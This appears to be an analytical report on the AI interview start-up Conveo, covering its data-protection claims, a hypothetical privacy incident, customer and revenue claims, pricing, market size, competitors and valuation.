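Achrekar describes Conveo as "SOC 2-certified, GDPR-compliant" and says it supports data hosting in the EU. SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a company's controls, not strictly speaking a certificate. A Type 1 report assesses the design of those controls on one date. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) does this for the security of one of its platforms. A Type 2 report also tests whether the controls worked over a period, which is much stronger evidence.

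Achrekar doesn't give the type, date or auditor of Conveo's report, and the privacy contract commits Conveo only to a security programme "aligned with" frameworks such as SOC 2. It does entitle clients to request current audit reports and a summary of the latest penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the system. A buyer should check whether the audit covered privacy or just security, and which suppliers it left out. For example, one SAP (2026) audit is described as excluding controls at subcontractors. At Conveo, a similar exclusion could apply to the companies that supply its speech and language models.

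A SOC 2 report cannot show that participants gave valid consent. Conveo alone also cannot make a study comply with the GDPR, because the client chooses the questions, the legal basis and the retention period.

Conveo stores data in the EU, but its contract permits transfers outside the European Economic Area with legal safeguards. It counts remote access as a transfer, so the rules would apply if an engineer in New York opened a recording stored in Belgium. Conveo's public list of subcontractors is therefore a better guide to where data may go than the location of its servers.

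Conveo also promises to notify clients within 72 hours of learning of a data breach. The client then normally has another 72 hours to report it to the regulator, so the regulator could learn of the breach six days after Conveo does. A buyer handling sensitive interviews should ask for notice within 24 hours.

### A child and a medicine label

Suppose a woman films herself pouring detergent at home. Her seven-year-old son walks in and says he hates the smell, and the label on a medicine box behind him shows her husband's name and the name of a diabetes drug. She agreed to the recording, but her husband did not, and nobody asked her to consent on her son's behalf. The label reveals health information, which has special protection under the GDPR. Conveo's standard terms prohibit clients from putting health data into the platform without written agreement.

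The AI moderator may not notice any of this, so a person has to deal with it after the interview:

1. Restrict access to the recording and stop any further analysis. If emotion recognition was on, the software may already have analysed the boy, and the duty to inform people covers children.
2. Tell the mother what the camera captured and ask whether she wants to withdraw the whole interview.
3. If she is happy to continue, cut the boy's remark and blur or remove the label. The Commission counts blurring faces as standard editing, so it needs no AI mark.
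4. Delete the unedited original, along with the same details in the transcript, translation, summaries and clips.
5. Check the searchable archive by looking for the drug's name and the boy's remark.

If the edit removes the moment when she spills the detergent, the company can pay her to film it again. It should also ask the remaining participants to clear the shelf, point the camera at the machine and film when nobody else is in the room.

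A pharmaceutical company that wanted to see the medicine box would normally need explicit consent to use the health information, from the husband if the medicine is his. It would also normally need a written agreement with Conveo before the first interview.

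## Judging the business: customers, prices, rivals and the next round

A brand that keeps years of interviews on Conveo's platform needs the company to survive, and the investors need it to become very large. Outsiders can't judge either prospect well, because Conveo has said very little about its finances, though it has said a lot about its customers.

| Measure | Public information | Status |
|---|---|---|
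| Money raised | $55.8 million | Disclosed |
| Staff | 80 in September 2026 | Disclosed |
| Customers | More than 400 enterprises, including more than 50 Fortune 500 brands | Claimed |
| StoryLines contracts | "Multi-million-dollar enterprise deals" | Claimed |
| Revenue growth | 24-fold in 2025, more than double in the first half of 2026 | Claimed by an investor |
| Revenue, valuation and customer retention | No figures | Missing |

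### Customers and revenue

Conveo reports more than 400 enterprises in its funding announcement, but more than 400 enterprise teams in its recruiting text on Y Combinator's site. De Hemptinne (2026) also reports teams in *Recommended AI Solutions for User Interview Moderation in 2026*, a guide that compares Conveo with four rivals. A group the size of Unilever could have ten such teams, so 400 teams might belong to far fewer companies. A trade directory reportedly lists only 45 brands, though that count may be old. The most useful figure would be the number of separate companies that paid for a study in the past year.

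The Fortune 500 claim should also be read carefully, because that list ranks American companies by revenue. Of the four companies Conveo names after the claim, only Google is on the list, through its parent company. Unilever and AB InBev are European, and Canva is Australian. Conveo may well have 50 American customers it doesn't name, or it may be using "Fortune 500" loosely for any very large company.

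The growth figures come from Bogaert, whose firm has invested in Conveo, and they don't include the starting revenue. If Conveo's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) was $50,000 at the start of 2025, 24-fold growth would have taken it to $1.2 million by December and more than $2.4 million by mid-2026. If it started at $200,000, it would have passed $9.6 million by mid-2026. Either starting figure is possible for a company that launched its first product in 2024.

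Bogaert also writes that existing accounts have "expanded significantly", which he considers the clearest sign that the product works. Companies usually measure such growth with net revenue retention, which is the amount that customers from a year ago pay now divided by the amount they paid then. Conveo's rival Outset puts its figure above 200%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The absence of human can sometimes be a feature, not a bug*.

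Even with a figure that high, many customers may be unhappy. Suppose ten clients each paid $50,000 last year. This year four leave, and the other six each raise their spending to $170,000. Net revenue retention is 204%, even though 40% of the clients have left. An investor should ask Conveo for its net revenue retention, the share of clients that left, and the share of revenue that comes from its largest client. If the company had $5 million in revenue and one StoryLines contract supplied $2 million of it, losing that client would cut sales by 40%.

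### What an interview costs the client

De Hemptinne's comparison covers languages, security and follow-up questions but not prices, so a buyer has to estimate them from indirect evidence. The lowest benchmark is a platform fee of $20 per interview, which Deng and colleagues paid another start-up in the trial about windows and doors.

One Conveo client reportedly runs 2,000 interviews a month. At $20 each, that would bring in $40,000 a month, or $480,000 a year. A contract worth $2 million a year would need something more:

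| Source of the extra revenue | What it would take |
|---|---|
| More interviews at $20 each | About 8,300 a month |
| A higher price for 2,000 interviews a month | About $83 each |
| Other services on top of the $480,000 | $1.52 million a year |

Conveo doesn't say whether "multi-million-dollar" refers to annual payments, so the contracts might also run for several years. A client paying $480,000 a year would pass $2 million early in the fifth year. Some of the money may also go straight to participants and panels. Conveo's usual recruitment cost through Respondent is $36 for half an hour, so 24,000 interviews a year would add $864,000 to the bill without adding much profit.

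Conveo could also charge far more than $20 per interview. Contrary Research's *Listen Labs*, a profile of a Conveo rival, puts the cost of a human-led in-depth interview in the United States at $800 to $1,500, including recruitment, transcription and analysis. Interviews with cancer specialists cost $3,000 to $5,000. De Hemptinne says Conveo's customers report spending up to 75% less than on traditional research. A 75% cut would reduce the $800 to $1,500 range to $200 to $375. At $200 each, 2,000 interviews a month would bring in $4.8 million a year. A client that large would surely negotiate a discount, but multi-million-dollar contracts are quite plausible at such prices.

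The saving depends on what the buyer compares Conveo's price with. In the windows trial, a human-moderated interview cost only $163, because that price covered the moderator and the participant but no analysis. Someone who can buy interviews for $163 would save nothing by paying Conveo $200, unless the analysis was worth the difference. A buyer should therefore compare Conveo's quote with the invoice for its last study and check that both cover the same work.

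### How much of the research market Conveo can reach

In its announcement, Conveo values the global insights industry at $153 billion. That is in line with ESOMAR, which estimated the industry's turnover at about $142 billion in 2023 and expected it to keep growing. The total includes research software, consultancies and published market reports as well as traditional research agencies. Contrary Research gives a similar $140 billion for 2024, and $93.4 billion for the narrower category of market research services in 2025, which is close to the $100 billion in Conveo's recruiting text.

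Most of this money pays for work that an AI moderator doesn't do, such as tracking supermarket sales or measuring television audiences. The recruiting text gives a figure of $30 billion for qualitative research, without a source. Conveo can also compete for some survey budgets, because it offers closed questions and tests of how much people would pay. The company mentions the trillions that companies spend on advertising and product development as well. That spending shows how costly a bad decision can be, but it isn't part of Conveo's market.

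Cheaper interviews could shrink the market. If AI moderators did half of the $30 billion of work at a quarter of the current price, companies' spending on that half would fall from $15 billion to $3.75 billion, shared among all the vendors. Spending would return to $15 billion only if companies ran four times as many interviews.

Contrary Research expects companies to buy more research as it gets cheaper. A manager at Unilever Europe lends this some support in Conveo's announcement, describing barely being able to fend off colleagues' requests for studies. But one enthusiastic customer chosen by the vendor is weak evidence for a fourfold increase, and research departments may take a while to find people with time to act on the findings.

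### Rivals and their money

Several of Conveo's rivals have more money or a richer owner.

| Company | Latest deal | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Listen Labs | Sold to Salesforce in November 2026 for a reported $2 billion | AI-moderated interviews with its own panel, plus digital twins |
| Simile | $200 million in July 2026, at a valuation of $2 billion | Digital twins that companies survey instead of people |
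| Outset | Raising $80 million in December 2026, at a valuation of $800 million | AI-moderated interviews, with participants from outside panels |
| Conveo | $50 million in September 2026, valuation undisclosed | AI-moderated interviews, repeated over time in StoryLines |
| Strella | $14 million Series A | Interviews by AI or human moderators |
| LATO | $4.7 million in November 2026 | AI-moderated interviews for investment funds |
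| Autentic AI | €1.5 million in October 2026 | AI-assisted research with consumers and experts |

Listen Labs is the closest comparison. It had interviewed more than a million people when it raised $69 million in January 2026, according to Research Live's *Listen Labs raises $69m*. The round valued it at $500 million. Palazzolo, in *A Customer Feedback Startup Is in Talks For $125 Million Financing*, later reported that it was discussing a new round at about $1.5 billion. The Next Web's *Salesforce closes Fin and eyes $2bn Listen Labs, Business Insider reports*, citing other outlets, says Listen Labs signed preliminary terms for that round and then withdrew.

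Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, completed its purchase of Listen Labs on 2 November (Salesforce, 2026). It can now offer interviews to the many companies that already use its marketing and service products, while Conveo has to win each of those clients separately. The sale also shows Conveo's investors how they might get their money back. Metinko (2026) suggests in *Listen Labs buy could be just the start in consumer research* that older research firms such as Nielsen and Kantar could be the next buyers.

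Outset is still independent. Three of its customers, Figma, Dropbox and HubSpot, are investing in its new round, Lichtenberg reports. Their investment is a better sign than a quotation on a website, but any future praise from them will come from shareholders. Outset has recorded more than 10 million minutes of interviews, or about 333,000 half-hour conversations.

Simile would replace interviews with digital twins of real consumers. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) describes companies putting their questions to these twins instead of doing ordinary market research. If Simile's revenue is about a third of Listen Labs' $30 million, as The Next Web reports, its $2 billion valuation is about 200 times revenue, which is a very high price. The windows trial gives much weaker support for predicting individuals than such a price would lead one to expect. But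 a manager who needs a rough answer the same day may accept a guess, and Conveo would then lose the study.

Strella and GetWhy compete on how they run a study. Contrary Research says Strella lets researchers choose between an AI and a human moderator, which suits a buyer who wants both in one project. GetWhy applies a 17-point quality test to every interview and reruns or discards those that fail, according to de Hemptinne. A buyer should ask Conveo for similar terms, because a vendor that replaces failed interviews has a reason to prevent them.

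Established survey companies can also add interviewing features. Contrary Research reports that Qualtrics, which had $1.5 billion in revenue in 2022, added AI follow-up questions to its surveys in 2024 and that more than a third of its customers upgraded to its AI features within a year. Many large brands already have a contract with Qualtrics, so their research managers could try its version without going through procurement again.

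New companies can enter the market quickly. The Recursive's *LATO Raises €4.28M for AI Due Diligence Agents* (2026) describes LATO, a Warsaw start-up founded this year with at most ten employees, which interviews customers and industry experts for funds deciding whether to buy a company. It completed more than 1,000 interviews in under four months and reached annualised revenue of over $1 million about 100 days after its first study. Even if it had earned at that rate from the beginning, it would have made only about $300 per interview. LATO's clients are investors with a deadline, so its price is a poor guide to what a detergent maker would pay, but the work is close to what Van Hove did at McKinsey. In Spain, Autentic AI is building its own network of participants, according to Tech.eu's *Spanish Autentic AI raises €1.5M to accelerate AI-powered market research* (2026).

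AI laboratories can also run interviews themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its own interviewing tool in December 2025 after using it to question 1,250 professionals about AI in their work. Yet Contrary Research lists Anthropic among Listen Labs' customers as of July 2026. A laboratory that can easily build an interviewer may still prefer to pay another company to find participants and run studies.

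### Whether Conveo's advantages will last

Stored studies are probably Conveo's best protection against rivals. A brand with two years of monthly interviews in StoryLines can compare this month's complaints with last year's. If it moved to another vendor, a new moderator and new coding would break that comparison, even if the brand kept all its recordings. The advantage grows with each month of interviews, so it is still small for StoryLines, which Conveo launched recently. It also isn't unique to Conveo. De Hemptinne writes that Listen Labs and GetWhy let clients search past studies too.

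Conveo also employs experienced market researchers. Niels Schillewaert, its head of research, founded Human8, an insights agency with 600 employees, and other staff came from the research company Ipsos. They can help nervous research teams design studies and defend the results. Software can't easily replace that help, but a rival with more money can hire similar people, and an adviser's time doesn't get cheaper as the number of interviews grows.

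Having large, well-known customers protects Conveo from rivals less than it might seem. Conveo, Listen Labs and Outset all count Google and Nestlé among their customers. Big companies evidently try several vendors at once or let each department pick its own, which makes it easier for Conveo to win their business but just as easy for a rival to do the same.

The products are also becoming hard to tell apart. All five platforms in de Hemptinne's comparison ask follow-up questions, work in at least 35 languages and have a SOC 2 report. Any vendor can buy speech recognition, language models and synthetic voices from the same few suppliers. When a supplier releases a better model, every vendor's interviews can improve within weeks, so Conveo gains little advantage over its rivals.

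Buyers shouldn't rely on a vendor's account of the remaining differences. De Hemptinne writes that Outset's interviewer is called "Leo", but Outset's chief executive, Aaron Cannon, told Lichtenberg that the company doesn't give its AI "a silly name". De Hemptinne also says Outset cannot read facial expressions or tone of voice, while Outset advertises research that "listens, sees, and understands". The products change quickly, so a comparison from July may be wrong by December. Buyers would learn more by running the same ten test interviews on two platforms than by reading a comparison table.

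Similar products usually lead to lower prices. The start-up in the windows trial charged $20 for an interview that would cost $200 or more at a quarter of the traditional price. Conveo can resist price cuts for a while by selling advice, recruitment and StoryLines with its interviews. A vendor that earns most of its money from interviews will find it harder to do so.

### Valuation, staff costs and the next round

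Conveo was worth $250 million after the deal if the investors received 20% of it for their $50 million, or $500 million if they received 10%. The next table shows how much annual revenue would justify each value at the prices buyers paid for three other research companies. Salesforce reportedly paid about 67 times revenue for Listen Labs. According to Contrary Research, investors paid about 8.5 times revenue for Qualtrics and about 3 times revenue for SurveyMonkey in 2023.

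| Price as a multiple of revenue | Revenue needed for $250 million | Revenue needed for $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 67, as for Listen Labs | $3.7 million | $7.5 million |
| 8.5, as for Qualtrics | $29 million | $59 million |
| 3, as for SurveyMonkey | $83 million | $167 million |

Conveo could plausibly have reached the first row already. It would probably need several more years of rapid growth to justify the same value as a mature software company. An investor who pays a Listen Labs price is therefore betting on that growth, or on another buyer like Salesforce appearing before growth slows.

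Most of the money will go on staff. McGregor reports that Conveo grew from 15 people in December 2025 to 80 by September. Bogaert puts the earlier number at 13 and Conveo's recruiting text puts it at about 20, but by all three accounts the company grew at least fourfold in nine months. If McGregor's figures are right, at least 65 of the 80 had joined since December, so a client's main contact may be fairly new to the product. Y Combinator now lists 90 employees, and Conveo says it is on track for 120 by the end of the year.

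If each person costs $200,000 a year, including taxes, benefits and office space, 80 people cost $16 million a year. The $200,000 figure is probably too high for the engineers in Belgium. Conveo advertises several experienced roles in New York at $150,000 to $190,000, and one in London or Antwerp at €60,000 to €85,000. With no revenue, the $50 million would pay 80 people for about three years, or 120 people for about two. The calculation leaves out model fees, participant payments and advertising.

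De Mesmaeker expects to raise a Series B of $50 million to $100 million in the first half of 2027, Metinko reports. That would be only four to ten months after Conveo announced its Series A. Even if Conveo employed 120 people for all ten months, they would cost $20 million, so it shouldn't need the new money to survive. It more likely wants to keep up with Outset and Salesforce, and to sell shares while investors are still paying high prices. His forecast isn't a commitment from any investor, and those prices may not last until June.

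The size of the next round could also be a sign of how well Conveo is doing. If it sold a 15% stake, raising $50 million would value the company at $333 million including the new money, and raising $100 million would value it at $667 million. If Conveo was worth $500 million after the Series A, it would have to raise about $88 million for the same stake to avoid a fall in value, which would make it worth about $588 million including the new money.

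Conveo looks more likely to be sold than to collapse over the next two years. A new owner might raise prices, merge the product with another or lose interest in smaller accounts. A client signing a contract now can protect itself with a fixed price per completed interview, the right to end the contract if Conveo is sold, and regular exports of its recordings, transcripts and theme labels in a format another vendor can read.
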